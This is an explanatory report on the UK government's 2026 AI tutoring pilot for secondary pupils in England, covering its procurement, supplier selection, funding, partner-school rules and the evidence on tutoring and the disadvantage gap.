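# The Department for Education's AI tutoring pilot in England

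## The pilot and how it has unfolded since January 2026

The AI Tutoring Tools Pioneers Programme is a UK government pilot in which eight suppliers develop and test software that tutors individual pupils in England's secondary schools. The government invited bids on 16 April 2026 in a press release, *Edtech and AI companies invited to help build safe AI tutoring tools*. It sought up to eight education technology ("edtech") companies or AI laboratories and offered each £300,000. The tools were to tutor pupils in Years 9 and 10 (aged 13 to 15) in English, maths, science and modern foreign languages.

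The government wanted tools that adapt to each pupil, give extra help when the pupil gets stuck and identify what the pupil needs to practise more. Teachers would get information on pupils' progress so they could adjust their lessons. Bidders had to design the tools with teachers, follow the national curriculum, meet the official safety standards for generative AI in education and show how their product would help disadvantaged pupils in particular. At the end of the pilot, the suppliers must report on its effects on pupils and teachers. Officials call the chosen suppliers "pioneers" and the state schools that joined their bids "partner schools".

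### School years, GCSEs and free school meals

Children in England start Year 1 at five and finish Year 11 at sixteen. At the end of Year 11, nearly all of them take GCSEs, national exams in separate subjects graded from 9 (the highest) to 1. Officials call grade 4 a standard pass and grade 5 a strong pass. The results largely determine which courses a pupil can take next. Schools usually teach GCSE courses over Years 10 and 11, though some begin in Year 9. The pilot therefore reaches pupils before or early in their GCSE courses and leaves out the exam year.

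"Disadvantaged" in English education policy usually means eligible for free school meals (FSM), which the state provides to pupils from low-income families. Schools record who qualifies, so officials can easily use eligibility as a measure of poverty, though a rough one because it excludes families just above the income limit. Nationally, 25.7% of pupils were eligible, according to the tender record, DSIT's *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*.

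### Generative AI, trials and effect sizes

Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound on request. Most AI tutors use one kind, the large language model. Developers train the model on a vast quantity of text to predict the next word or part of a word, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. The model can explain a step in algebra in several ways or correct a paragraph of French, but it can also produce a wrong explanation as fluently as a right one. A general-purpose chatbot will often do a pupil's homework when asked. Researchers call it "cognitive offloading" when pupils hand over their thinking in this way. Developers of tutoring tools try to limit it by instructing the model to ask questions and give hints, and they may add curriculum materials and a record of the pupil's earlier work.

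It is hard to tell whether pupils learn more with such a tool by watching those who use it. A pupil who opens a tutoring app every evening may be keener than her classmates and would have improved anyway. In a randomised controlled trial, pupils, classes or schools are chosen at random to get the tool. If enough take part, the two groups start out much alike in motivation, earlier results and help at home, so researchers can attribute a later difference in test scores to the tool.

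They usually express that difference as an effect size:

effect size = (average score with the tool − average score without it) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

The standard deviation measures how widely pupils' scores spread around the average. If it is 20 marks and the group with the tool scores 4 marks higher on average, the effect size is 0.2. That is enough to move a pupil from the middle of the comparison group to above about 58% of it, if scores follow a bell curve. Dividing by the spread lets researchers compare trials that used different tests. The Education Endowment Foundation (EEF), a charity that funds trials in England's schools, also translates effect sizes into months of additional progress, and ministers tend to quote the months.

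### Which department runs the pilot

The Department for Education (DfE) managed the pilot with the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a team that built and tested AI for public services. The DfE is responsible for schools in England; Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland run their own. The incubator was part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which made technology policy for the UK until a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, abolished it in 2026.

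DSIT, which no longer exists, was the buyer for the pilot. It published the tender and awarded the contracts to the eight suppliers, and its office took press enquiries about the April invitation to bid. News reports often present the pilot as the DfE's own. Kenney's *DfE invites bids from AI tutoring pilot partners* did so in April in Schools Week, a newspaper for the school sector. The DfE had announced the plan and consulted the market in its own name. In a written answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Schools*, it described the announcement as its own, made in partnership with DSIT.

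DSIT accepted only state-funded schools in England as partners and said the programme aimed to improve attainment for pupils "across England". However, Computer Weekly's *Six companies selected as AI tutoring development partners* described tools for pupils around the UK.

### From marking tools to tutoring contracts

The government had paid companies to build classroom AI before the pilot. The UK government's *AI teacher tools set to break down barriers to opportunity* (2025) announced £1 million on 13 January 2025 for 16 developers of tools that help teachers mark work and write feedback, with prototypes due that April. DSIT put another £3 million into what is now the AI Content Store, a library of curriculum guidance, lesson plans and anonymised pupil work for developers to use. According to the government, training on this material could raise the accuracy of AI feedback from 67% to 92%.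 These figures are about marking and don't show whether pupils learn more from an AI tutor.

A second round followed, again worth up to £1 million. *Project_9906 AI Tools for Education Phase 2* (DfE, 2025) records six awards out of a possible ten, for work between October 2025 and the end of June 2026. The five contracts it itemises ranged from about £110,000 to £191,000 before value added tax (VAT). The money was for piloting and testing prototypes in working conditions, and the DfE ruled out using it to buy or adopt a finished product.

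The tutoring pilot has the same restriction but gives each company more money than the £62,500 that the first 16 developers received on average. The larger change is that pupils use the tutoring tools directly, whereas teachers could check a marking tool's feedback before passing it on. Ben Williamson has analysed the three years of English policy that led to the pilot. As Downes (2026) summarises his analysis in *Prototype testing, scaling, and standardizing AI tutors in schools*, Williamson sees a continuous progression from prototypes through pilot testing to a standard form of AI tutoring in schools nationwide.

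The UK government announced the tutoring plan on 26 January 2026 in *450,000 disadvantaged pupils could benefit from AI tutoring tools*.

| Date in 2026 | Step |
|---|---|
| 26 January | The DfE announces AI tutoring tools for schools |
| 13 February | The DfE opens a market consultation |
| 18 February | Date set for the DfE's online meeting with suppliers |
| 25 February | The consultation closes |
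| 16 April | The government invites companies to bid |
| 17 April | DSIT publishes the tender notice |
| 5 May | Deadline for companies to register interest |
| 6 May | DSIT publishes a further tender notice under a new procurement number |
| 16 June | DSIT publishes the award notice |
| 2 July | DSIT revises the award notice and publishes a termination notice |
| 3 July | DSIT publishes the contract details |

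In its January release, the government wrote that it "is running a tender", but companies could not yet bid. DfE's *AI Tutoring Tools for Education* (2026), the notice of 13 February, shows that the department was still consulting the market, asking suppliers what they could offer before it decided what to buy. It wanted to know what made safe, curriculum-aligned tools hard to build, how suppliers might produce evidence that their tools worked, how the tools could exchange data with school systems and how they could spread nationally. The department expected a tender notice on 11 March. DSIT published one on 17 April, more than five weeks after that date and nearly twelve weeks after the January release.

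The budget grew over the same weeks, from the DfE's February estimate of £1.5 million before VAT to £2.4 million for eight contracts at £300,000 each.

### From the June awards to December

DSIT filled all eight places. Kenney named the winners in June in *Talk to us before rolling out AI tools, tutors tell DfE*, and they included Google and the exams company Pearson. Later that month the government publicised only six names, so some reports give that number. Computer Weekly quoted the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, praising six organisations "based here at home". Google and a company called Flint held the other two contracts.

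By July, the consultancy PA Consulting had replaced Google on the list, Kenney (2026) reported in *Google no longer helping government develop AI tutoring tools for schools*. The article appeared in the same week that DSIT was dissolved, and Kenney could not establish whether the DfE would now run the pilot alone or share it with the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade.

The government said in January that teachers and companies would start working together in the summer term, and in April that testing in schools would begin "from this summer". DSIT did not publish the contract details until 3 July, and most English schools close for the summer in the second half of that month. Any work with pupils before the holidays must have been brief, unless suppliers started before the details were published. DSIT had also planned for some suppliers to try their tools in additional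 schools from September, including schools in poorer areas or with less developed technology.

The fullest public plan for the pilot year is on i.AI's web page *AI Classroom Tutors*, in a version archived on 2 July. Companies and their partner schools would revise existing products together, looking at how a tool can fit with lesson content in and out of the classroom. They would also test ways to pass on information about pupils' learning without exposing private data. i.AI would share what it learned with the wider industry through a "Reading Room" in the AI Content Store. The team listed the project's phase as "discovery", the government's usual term for the first stage of a digital project, when a team works out what users need.

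i.AI promised on the same page to give updates in the summer of 2026. No progress report had been found by early December. There are no public results, and no public count of the pupils who have used the tools.

Several other announcements since August are easy to mistake for news of the pilot's progress:

- Tes' *DfE awards £300K contract for school AI benchmarks* (2026) concerns a consultancy that will write national standards for teachers' use of AI and other technology. The sum matches a pioneer's contract, but the work is separate.
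- Lucas (2026), in *Evidence of ed tech impact often 'insufficient'*, covers a different government-funded pilot, which found the evidence behind edtech products often "fragmented".
- The EEF is recruiting schools for three randomised trials of AI in Years 9 and 10, planned for spring and summer 2027. Two of them use Google Gemini or Microsoft Copilot, general products that schools can already get, and the trials are not part of the Pioneers Programme.

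Medly AI, one of the pilot's suppliers, raised $8 million from investors in August, weeks after winning its contract (Stanciuc, 2026, *Medly AI raises $8m*). That is roughly twenty times what the government is paying it, so the pilot money may be a minor influence on the company's product.

### When schools are supposed to get the tools

In January the government said the tools would be available to schools "by the end of 2027", which sets a latest date and sounds like a commitment. In April it described an aim to make successful tools available nationally "from 2027". This gives an earliest date and covers only the tools that do well in testing. A national launch in December 2027 would be consistent with both statements.

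Even that leaves little time, because the year of work that i.AI described in July 2026 runs to the summer of 2027. The pioneers' contracts pay for research and development. According to DSIT's award record, also titled *AI Tutoring Tools Pioneer Programme*, tutoring tools are to be bought separately later. The pilot took four months to go from market consultation to contract award, under an exemption from the normal procurement rules. If a national purchase took as long and waited for the pilot's findings, it would last through most of the autumn of 2027, before any school had set up an account or trained a teacher. The DfE's first estimate, in February, was that the contracts would run until May 2028.

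Officials could shorten this by starting the purchase before the pilot ends, or by publishing a quality standard and letting schools choose among products that meet it. They have not said which they intend. The launch is not certain either. Susan Acland-Hood, the DfE's most senior official, told Parliament's education committee that the department would evaluate the products carefully, and Kenney quotes her as saying, "If it does not work, we will not do it".

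## Why the government wants tutoring for disadvantaged pupils

The government's argument for AI tutoring has four steps: pupils from poorer families get lower grades; one-to-one tutoring raises attainment; richer families can afford it but many poorer ones can't; and AI could provide something similar at scale. In January the UK government described one-to-one support as "often only available to a privileged few". Official statistics firmly support the claim about grades. The research on tutoring is fairly good but concerns human tutors, and the gap between rich and poor in private tuition is narrower than ministers suggest. When DSIT awarded the contracts, the government only hoped that AI could provide similar help at scale, and the pilot is partly meant to find out whether it can.

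### The attainment gap

Ministers said in January that only one in four disadvantaged pupils gets grade 5 or above in both English and maths, compared with more than half of their peers. *Key stage 4 performance*, the Department for Education's official release on GCSE results, reported a gap of 27.3 percentage points in 2025, up from 25.2 in 2019. Officials also use Attainment 8, a score out of 90 that adds up a pupil's grades in eight subjects, normally counting English and maths twice. Disadvantaged pupils averaged 34.9 in 2025 and other pupils 50.4, a difference of about a grade and a half per subject on average.

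In these statistics, disadvantaged pupils are those who qualified for free school meals at any point in the previous six years, have been in local authority care, or left care through adoption. In 2025, they made up 28.2% of pupils finishing Year 11.

Grading standards have shifted, so the department measures the gap by ranking all pupils on their English and maths grades and comparing the typical positions of disadvantaged pupils and the rest. A score of zero on its index would mean that disadvantaged pupils do as well as everyone else. The index fell from 4.07 in 2011 to 3.66 in 2017, climbed to 3.94 by 2023 and stood at 3.92 in 2025. The Education Policy Institute (2026), a research organisation, measures the gap in months of learning. It found a gap of 19.0 months in 2025, up from 18.8 the year before and the joint highest since its series began in 2013.

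The official gap narrowed very slightly in 2025, while the institute's widened. The difference is partly due to Universal Credit, the benefit that replaced most older payments to low-income households. While introducing it, the government let pupils keep their free meals even if their families' incomes rose. The official disadvantaged group therefore gained pupils who were no longer poor, and their results can raise the group's average even if no poor pupil does better. The institute now counts everyone who has ever been eligible for free meals, which makes its figures more consistent from year to year.

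Kenney (2026) reports in *9 things we learned from 2026 key stage 4 data* that the disadvantage gap in the 2026 GCSEs fell by the largest amount since before the pandemic, but experts said the Universal Credit rules made it impossible to tell whether the improvement was real. The gap also remained wider than before the pandemic, according to Tes' *Disadvantage gap at GCSE narrows but still above pre-pandemic level* (2026).

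The government's 2026 schools white paper, *Every Child Achieving and Thriving*, commits it to halving the gap, which goes far beyond a return to the 2019 level. The April invitation to bid presented the tutoring tools as building on that paper. Halving the institute's figure would mean cutting it from 19.0 months to 9.5. On the official index, the gap shrank by about a tenth in its best period, from 2011 to 2017. Neither of the government's press releases on the pilot includes an estimate of how much of the promised reduction should come from AI tutoring.

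The causes of the gap also limit what a tutor in Years 9 and 10 can do about it. The Education Policy Institute found that higher absence among disadvantaged pupils accounts for all of the widening between 2019 and 2023, and a tool used in lessons doesn't help pupils who are absent. Joint research by the institute and the Education Endowment Foundation, reported in the foundation's *44% of the GCSE disadvantage gap is locked in by age 11*, found that 44% of the GCSE gap already exists at that age. "Locked in" may be too strong, since a pupil who is behind at 11 can still catch up, but much of the gap is already there when the pilot starts at 13.

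### Where the "five months" comes from

In January the government said one-to-one tutoring can speed up a pupil's learning by "around five months". By April it was saying "up to 5 months". The number matches the headline result in the Education Endowment Foundation's *One to one tuition*, part of an online toolkit that summarises research for teachers. The charity last reviewed this evidence in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT came out. It defines one-to-one tuition as intensive individual support from "a teacher, teaching assistant or other adult", so the five-month figure is for human tutors. The charity adds that studies involving digital technology had broadly similar effects, but given the definition and the date, these studies are very unlikely to have tested a chatbot working on its own.

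The number is based on 123 studies from seven countries. Each study had to take place in schools and compare tutored pupils with similar pupils who had no tutoring, though not all of them assigned pupils at random. The Education Endowment Foundation combines the effect sizes into an average, then looks it up in a conversion table in its *Teaching and Learning / Early Years Toolkit guide* (2023). The relevant rows are below. The third column assumes that scores follow a bell curve.

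| Months of extra progress | Effect size | Share of the comparison group that a middling pupil would overtake or already beat | Tuition results in this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 0.10 to 0.18 | 54% to 57% | Maths |
| +4 | 0.27 to 0.35 | 61% to 64% | Secondary schools |
| +5 | 0.36 to 0.44 | 64% to 67% | All studies |
| +6 | 0.45 to 0.52 | 67% to 70% | Primary schools; literacy |

In the table, twelve months' progress corresponds to an effect size of 0.96 to 1.00, or roughly one standard deviation. Teenagers usually advance by less than that in a year, so the same effect size could fairly count as more months for a 14-year-old than for a 7-year-old. The months are best read as a label for the size of an effect.

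The months used to measure tutoring's effect are a different unit from the months in the 19-month attainment gap, which the Education Policy Institute derives from pupils' positions in a national ranking. A five-month gain from tutoring would therefore not necessarily close about a quarter of the gap.

For the pupils in the pilot, the secondary school figure of four months is a better starting point than five, and for maths the evidence points to about two months. The charity gives no separate results for science or foreign languages, the pilot's other subjects. The April wording, "up to", is wrong because five months is an average, and the results for some groups of studies are higher.

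The best results came from sessions of about 30 minutes, three to five times a week, for up to ten weeks. That is at most 15 to 25 hours in total, on top of normal lessons and explicitly linked to them. The most helpful finding for the government comes from studies in England, where pupils eligible for free school meals typically gained more than others, as did pupils with low attainment.

The charity rates the strength of this evidence as moderate, or three "padlocks" out of five. With more than 120 studies, the topic started with all five, but the charity removed two. It removed one because people connected with the tutoring, such as commercial providers, had evaluated a large share of the programmes, and such evaluations tend to report larger effects. It removed the other because results varied widely for reasons the reviewers couldn't explain. The true average may well be lower than five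 months, but with this many studies, it is unlikely that tutoring has no effect.

It is less clear that tutoring has to be one-to-one. In some studies pupils learned as much or more in groups of two or three. Peer tutoring, in which pupils teach one another, also averages five months' extra progress and costs much less, according to the toolkit guide. The charity suggests that very small groups may work because they allow close interaction and prompt feedback. If so, software might reproduce much of that teaching. But it would be less able to replace a tutor if pupils work harder because an adult knows them and expects them to turn up. Studies of human tutors can't separate these explanations, so the case for AI tutoring has to rest on trials of AI tutors.

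### Who has private tuition

Better-off pupils are more likely to have a private tutor, as ministers say, but the gap seems smaller than the government's phrase "far more likely" suggests. *Private Tutoring 2026*, from the social mobility charity the Sutton Trust, reports that 30% of pupils from the best-off households had received private tuition at some point, against 23% from the worst-off. The figures come from a 2025 Ipsos survey of 3,214 secondary pupils in England and Wales.

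The difference was larger a few years ago, when The Independent's *Three in 10 secondary school children have had private tuition, survey finds* reported 35% against 21% from an earlier wave of the same research. The survey leaves out independent schools, which educate about 6% of pupils in England and mostly charge fees, so it misses many of the richest families. It also counts a pupil who had three sessions before an exam the same as one who has seen a tutor weekly since primary school. If richer families buy more hours or better tutors, the inequality is greater than the gap of seven percentage points suggests.

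In these figures, private tuition varies more by where pupils live and their ethnic background than by household wealth. In London 45% of pupils had had private tuition, compared with 27% in the rest of England. The share was 64% among Black pupils, 50% among Asian pupils and 20% among White pupils. In deprived areas 65% of Black pupils had ever had a private tutor, compared with 10% of White pupils, so a policy that treats disadvantaged pupils as a single group without tutors overlooks most of these differences.

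Overall, 29% of pupils had received private tuition, up from 18% in 2005. They were most likely to have it in Year 11 (25%), followed by Year 10 (10%). The pilot leaves out Year 11.

Recent prices are harder to find, but the Sutton Trust's *Private tuition still common for secondary school pupils* (2018) gave a typical rate of about £24 an hour, or £27 in London. At £24, an hour a week over a 39-week school year would cost £936, and prices have presumably risen since. That fits the UK government's statement in April that private tutoring can cost "hundreds or even thousands of pounds a year". To widen access to human tutors, the trust's *One in four teachers take on private tuition outside of school* proposed vouchers for families who couldn't afford tutoring and asked agencies to teach more disadvantaged pupils for free.

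By contrast, slightly more of the worst-off pupils (22%) than the best-off (19%) in the 2025 survey had received one-to-one or small-group tutoring organised by their school that year. Pupils who were falling behind were also more likely to get it. Tutoring does reach poorer pupils when the state pays and schools choose who takes part, and England has tried this on a national scale.

### The National Tutoring Programme

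The previous Conservative government set up the National Tutoring Programme in 2020 to help pupils catch up after the pandemic closed schools. It subsidised tutoring by approved outside organisations and paid for mentors based in schools. From the second year, it also gave schools money to arrange tutoring themselves, and this became the main route. When the programme ended in the summer of 2024, pupils had started more than five million courses, though some pupils took several.

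In the first year, schools could buy 15 hours of one-to-one tuition for an average of £167 to £180 per pupil, according to the Education Endowment Foundation. The government paid the other three-quarters of the cost, which implies a full price of roughly £670 to £720. At that price, a course for each of the 450,000 pupils the government now talks about would cost around £300 million or more, while the whole AI pilot has a budget of £2.4 million. That difference explains much of AI's appeal to ministers, although nobody has published a price for the finished tools.

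Tutoring does well in trials, but its measured effects at national scale were disappointing compared with the toolkit's five months. The National Foundation for Educational Research, a research charity, evaluated the programme. For the first year, it found no clear average gain among disadvantaged pupils in schools that used the outside tutors. That doesn't show that the tutoring failed, because only a minority of pupils in each school took part, and any effect on them would have been hard to detect in the average. For the second year, it found small gains in some subjects from tutoring that schools had organised.

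The programme also struggled to reach disadvantaged pupils. Ministers wanted 65% of the pupils taught by outside tutors and mentors to be disadvantaged, but dropped the target in 2022 when take-up was poor. But the Sutton Trust, a charity, suggested that the programme had given a wider range of pupils access to tutoring, the Independent reported.

The subsidy shrank each year and then stopped, which left schools to pay for tutoring from their general budgets. In a 2025 poll of teachers cited by the Sutton Trust, 58% of schools had cut their tutoring compared with the year before. In the National Education Union's *Sutton Trust on private tutoring*, Daniel Kebede, who leads the union, the country's largest for teachers, blamed the end of the programme. The share of pupils who said they received tutoring at school fell only slightly, from 22% in 2023 to 20% in 2025. Both findings can be true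 if schools kept tutoring but offered fewer hours. About a quarter of the pupils surveyed also didn't know whether they had received any.

AI would remove one obstacle the programme faced, the shortage of good tutors where they were needed. Schools would still have to find time in the timetable, choose the pupils and get them to attend. They would also need money after the initial funding ran out.

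### The 450,000 pupils

In January the government said the tools could support up to 450,000 pupils a year on free school meals in Years 9 to 11. In April it described tools for Years 9 and 10 only, but kept the figure at 450,000. Dropping one of the three year groups should have cut the figure by about a third.

The school census makes it possible to check which version fits. According to the Department for Education's *Schools, pupils and their characteristics*, state-funded secondary schools had 3,671,427 pupils in January 2025, the latest count available when ministers announced the plan. That total includes sixth-formers, who are in the two years after GCSEs. If there were about half a million of them, which is a rough assumption, the sum for each younger year group, at the national free-school-meals rate of 25.7%, is:

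(3,671,427 − 500,000) ÷ 5 ≈ 634,000 pupils

634,000 × 25.7% ≈ 163,000 eligible pupils

The table tests how much the assumption about sixth forms matters.

| Assumption | Pupils per year group | Eligible in Years 9 and 10 | Eligible in Years 9 to 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sixth-formers at all | 734,000 | 377,000 | 566,000 |
| Half a million sixth-formers | 634,000 | 326,000 | 489,000 |
| Sixth-form years as large as the others | 524,000 | 270,000 | 404,000 |

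The figure of 450,000 fits three year groups but is too high for two, even if no secondary school had a sixth form. Special schools and alternative provision, which takes pupils who cannot attend a mainstream school, together had only about 182,000 pupils of all ages, so they could not plausibly make up the difference. Even under the wider official definition of disadvantage, which covers 28.2% of pupils, two year groups of 634,000 each would include only about 358,000 disadvantaged pupils.

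A fair estimate for Years 9 and 10 is therefore about 330,000 eligible pupils. The government may have been thinking of a later national service that includes Year 11, since it wrote in April of tools with "the potential to scale", but it didn't explain this. The number of eligible pupils will also change regardless of the tools. Eligibility rose to 26.5% in January 2026, and the government had announced that every child in a household on Universal Credit would qualify from that September.

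All these figures count eligible pupils, and far fewer may use a tool regularly. If AI tutoring reached 22% of the 450,000 eligible pupils, the same share of poorer pupils that school tutoring reached in 2025, about 99,000 would use it. Some of them would log in a few times and stop. The research on human tutors is about pupils who had several sessions a week, so the number of accounts opened would be a poor measure of learning.

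The government wants the tools to help "all pupils", and in its January announcement it also wanted them to push the most able to go further. If everyone gains equally, disadvantaged pupils learn more but stay just as far behind in the rankings. The gap between them and their classmates narrows only if they use the tools more or get more out of each hour. That could happen if schools give them extra sessions, as schools did with human tutoring. But if pupils mainly use the tools at home, those with a quiet room and their own laptop may benefit most.

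### Devices and internet access

A pupil needs a working device and a reliable connection to use an AI tutor. A lack of these was a serious problem when schools closed during the pandemic, and the government at the time gave out nearly two million laptops and tablets. Many of those devices are now old, and the pupils who received them in Years 9 and 10 have since left school.

In April, the current UK government cited an additional £325 million for school connectivity up to 2029/30 as a way to narrow the digital divide. Divided equally among the roughly 22,000 schools outside the independent sector, that would be a little under £15,000 each. As the government described it, the funding does not cover laptops for pupils or broadband at home. The spending also continues for two years or more after the tutoring tools are due, so some schools could be offered a tutor before their network can support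 a whole class using it.

Lacking an internet connection at home matters less if pupils use the tools in school, as they are due to do in the pilot, under teacher supervision. Schools then have to supply enough devices and decide which part of the day the tutoring replaces. Tutoring after school would be additional to lessons, as the research on human tutors recommends, but staff would have to supervise it. Setting it as homework would be the cheapest option for the school, but would rely most on what each family has at home.

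## How the companies were chosen, paid and replaced

Between February and July 2026, officials arranged eight research contracts for AI tutoring. The usual procurement rules did not apply, so they largely designed their own competition. The entry conditions suited companies that already had products in schools. One winner, Google, was off the list within weeks, apparently because it and the government couldn't agree terms.

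### From consultation to invitation

In its February consultation, the DfE expected contracts to start on 15 June and run for 23 months, with a possible extension to May 2029. It marked the work as particularly suitable for small businesses and voluntary organisations. After the online meeting on 18 February, the DfE invited all suppliers to answer a written questionnaire that would help it decide how to buy. The first link to the questionnaire didn't work, and the department announced a replacement on 19 February, six days before the consultation closed.

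By the time the tender notice appeared on 17 April, DSIT had taken over as buyer and the budget had grown by 60%. In February the DfE had classed the work as information technology services, worth more than the threshold at which the full procurement rules normally apply. DSIT instead treated it as research and development, which is exempt from most of those rules.

DSIT called the competition an "informal procurement process" and ran it mainly by invitation. According to the UK government's April press release, officials would contact "a select number" of companies directly. Any other company that thought it met the conditions could register its interest by noon on 5 May. DSIT published three versions of the notice within eight minutes on 17 April and a fourth on 29 April. The first version gave the deadline as 1 May, although the press release from the day before gave it as 5 May.

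Uninvited companies had to register through a listing called "AI Tutoring Tools Reading Room – DfE Content Store". The listing's notice survives in a copy, *AI Tutoring Tools Reading Room*, on Stotles, a website that tracks public tenders. The copy includes the general description of the pioneer contracts but none of the entry conditions. A company looking for a contract to develop AI tutors could easily have missed the listing because it was named after a document library.

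Everyone who had registered or been invited was due to get the same questionnaire on 5 May, which made the two groups formally equal from then on, though they may not have been before. A company that first learned of the competition from the notice had ten full working days to register, and it also had to start looking for partner schools. DSIT didn't name the invited companies in the notice or explain how it had picked them, and its award record doesn't show whether any winners came from outside the invited group.

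On 6 May, the day after registration closed, DSIT published another tender notice under a new procurement number. The title of the resulting award includes the words "6th of May 2026 Update". The award notice doesn't make the sequence clear, because DSIT gave the same reference number in it for the original notice and its update. The procurement record contains no reason for the second notice and no list of changes, so it is unclear whether the conditions or the deadline changed.

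Officials assessed the companies in two main steps, first checking whether each met the entry conditions ("pre-qualification") and then scoring its technical capability. The scoring was "moderated", which normally means that several assessors mark an application separately and then agree on a score. DSIT later described the same process as a participation stage followed by two stages of award criteria. It announced the awards on 16 June, so companies had to complete the questionnaire and officials had to mark it, all within six weeks.

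### The research exemption

The *Procurement Act 2023* governs most large purchases by UK government departments, but departments can award some kinds of contract without following its main rules, including contracts for research and development services. These contracts qualify only if the department intends the services to benefit the public and the contract does not also include goods or building works.

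The services must also include at least one of four activities:

- research to gain new knowledge, with no particular use in view
- research aimed at a particular objective
- development that uses existing knowledge to start new products or services, or to improve existing ones substantially
- making and testing prototypes

DSIT relied on the second and third. It argued that no product on the market met its whole specification to a high standard, partly because the specification included a digital version of the national curriculum that the government had not yet published. It also considered existing AI tutors "limited in quantity, scope and evidence base".

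The exemption is compatible with a competition that only companies with a working product could enter, because development under the Act includes substantial improvement of an existing product. The government's *Guidance* (2025) on exempted contracts also fits the pilot quite well. It describes programmes that develop technology for the benefit of a whole market, including technology that the department does not need to buy.

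The same guidance sets out two other ways to pay for research. A department can award a contract for a prototype without a competition, as the DfE did for its second round of AI tools for teachers, according to Find a Tender, the government's procurement website. A department can also run a regular competition that includes a research phase, then buy the resulting product.

The second alternative would have suited a government that wanted tools in schools by the end of 2027, because a successful tool could have gone from testing to purchase within one competition. The route DSIT chose requires a separate procurement later, but companies outside the pilot can compete in it, and the government has not committed to buying anything before it knows whether the tools work.

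DSIT broadly followed the structure of a regular competition but warned that its notices would omit some of the information that procurement regulations require. Exempt contracts are still subject to a few general duties, but there is less public information about this competition than there would be for an ordinary contract of the same size.

### What the contracts buy

DSIT is paying the companies to research and help design a common standard for AI tutoring tools and to start developing tools that meet it. The contracts do not give schools the right to use a pioneer's product after the pilot ends.

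"Standard" here means a shared description of what a good AI tutor should do. DSIT wanted it to be "all-encompassing" and to cover the digital curriculum and several sources of data, but it did not publish a draft with the notice. The standard could matter more than any of the eight prototypes, because officials could use it to decide which products schools may buy. The companies that help to write it are involved for their expertise, and it would be hard to write a realistic standard without that. But they also have a chance to shape a test that their own products may later have to pass, and there is a risk that the standard ends up describing what the eight companies already sell.

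### Which companies could bid

DSIT offered companies two ways to qualify. An edtech company could qualify if it had delivered products at scale in England and had access to strong AI expertise. An AI company could qualify if it had delivered innovative AI products at scale and had access to strong expertise in English schools. In both cases, a partner could provide the expertise, so companies could bid as a consortium.

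DSIT gave no minimum number of pupils, schools or customers for "scale". It was also inconsistent about where scale was needed. It required proof of scale in only one of the two fields, but listed experience with generative AI products "at scale" among what counted as strong expertise in the other. An edtech company with many schools as customers and a small AI feature couldn't have been sure it qualified.

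Each bidder also needed a mature product that secondary-age pupils or their teachers had already used in a school or tutoring setting, not just in laboratory tests. The product did not have to be a complete tutor. DSIT's examples included tools that give feedback on written work, generate practice questions or track pupils' progress.

These rules shut out new companies that had an idea but no users, and university teams whose software had never been used outside research. A foreign edtech company with millions of pupils elsewhere would have needed a partner with experience in England. Large AI laboratories could qualify more easily, since they could count their worldwide scale and bring in an education company to meet the other requirements. DSIT said it welcomed small businesses, but they needed either significant scale in English secondary schools or a partner that already had scale.

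The published conditions covered how widely a product was used and how mature it was. They did not require a trial showing that pupils had learned more, even though DSIT had complained that there was little evidence behind existing tools. Officials may have asked for such evidence in the technical questionnaire. Under the conditions in the notice alone, a popular product could have entered without any evidence that it improved results, while one with a good trial might have been excluded because it had too few users.

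### Which schools could take part

Every bidder had to bring three or four partner schools, all of them state-funded and in England. Between them the schools needed at least 500 pupils in Years 9 and 10. Three schools with 84 pupils in each of the two year groups would have been enough, so the rule kept out only groups of very small schools. If all eight companies met the minimum exactly, the pilot would start with 4,000 pupils in 24 to 32 schools. (Whether 500 pupils are enough to test a tool depends on how the test is designed.)

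At least three of each bidder's schools had to have more than 25.7% of pupils eligible for free school meals, the national average at the time. No more than one could be a school that admits pupils by ability.

The threshold directs the pilot towards poorer schools but gives no priority to the poorest. A school with 26% of pupils on free meals qualified as easily as one with 60%, though 26% was slightly below the January 2026 average of 26.5%. A bidder whose schools all just cleared the threshold might have had fewer than 130 eligible pupils among its 500.

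The schools also had to meet conditions on inspection by Ofsted, England's schools inspectorate. Ofsted changed its grading system twice in this period, so DSIT set different conditions for each system.

| Date of last inspection | What the school needed |
|---|---|
| Before September 2024 | An overall grade of Good or Outstanding |
| September 2024 to November 2025 | Good or Outstanding for leadership and management |
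| From November 2025 | At least the "expected standard" for leadership and governance |

The three tests differ in strictness. A school with good leaders but weak teaching could qualify if inspectors visited in 2025, but not if they visited in 2023 and gave it a low overall grade.

DSIT excluded schools that were in one of Ofsted's "categories of concern", had unresolved safeguarding or compliance problems that involved the DfE, or belonged to an academy trust under a "notice to improve". An academy trust is a charity that runs one or more state schools independently of the local council. The DfE issues these notices to trusts with serious financial or management failings.

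There are good reasons to keep struggling schools out of an early software test. Their leaders have more urgent work, and a faulty product could do more harm there. But these schools teach many of the pupils the government most wants to help. Well-run schools are more likely to find time for the tool, train staff and notice mistakes, so the first results may look better than an average school could achieve.

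The rules probably also helped large academy trusts, because a company could fill all its places by persuading one trust with several eligible schools instead of negotiating with three or four head teachers. Companies that already had customers among poorer, well-graded secondary schools had a similar advantage over those with none.

DSIT knew that the first group of schools would be narrow. It planned to add others from September only "as needed". It wanted a regional mix across the eight but did not require individual bidders to cover several regions. The award record does not list partner schools, so it doesn't show whether DSIT got that mix.

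### What each company is paid

The eight contracts are identical and worth £300,000 each:

8 × £300,000 = £2,400,000 before VAT

£2,400,000 × 1.2 = £2,880,000 with VAT at 20%

The reported figures of £2.88 million for the programme and £360,000 per company include VAT. Companies have to pass this VAT to the tax authority, so the figures without it are closer to what the pioneers can spend. Because the price was fixed, companies competed on quality rather than price.

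The DfE's February estimate of £1.5 million before VAT was enough for five contracts of this size. The DfE had not yet announced how many companies it wanted, so the increase may reflect more companies, higher pay for each or both.

At the minimum of 500 pupils, £300,000 comes to £600 per pupil. The money pays for research, design work and meetings with teachers, and a finished tool could serve many more pupils at little extra cost, so £600 is not the price of a year's AI tutoring. The pilot is small, and £300,000 is a trivial sum for a multinational such as Google or Pearson, which presumably had other reasons to bid. The contracts also offer regular contact with teachers and officials and a part in designing the standard.

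### Who owns the results

DSIT decided that it and i.AI would own the standard and the information that participants, including schools, share with the suppliers. They are to pass this on to the rest of the market. Each company owns the intellectual property it creates for its own prototype, and DSIT said this would "not be widely shared".

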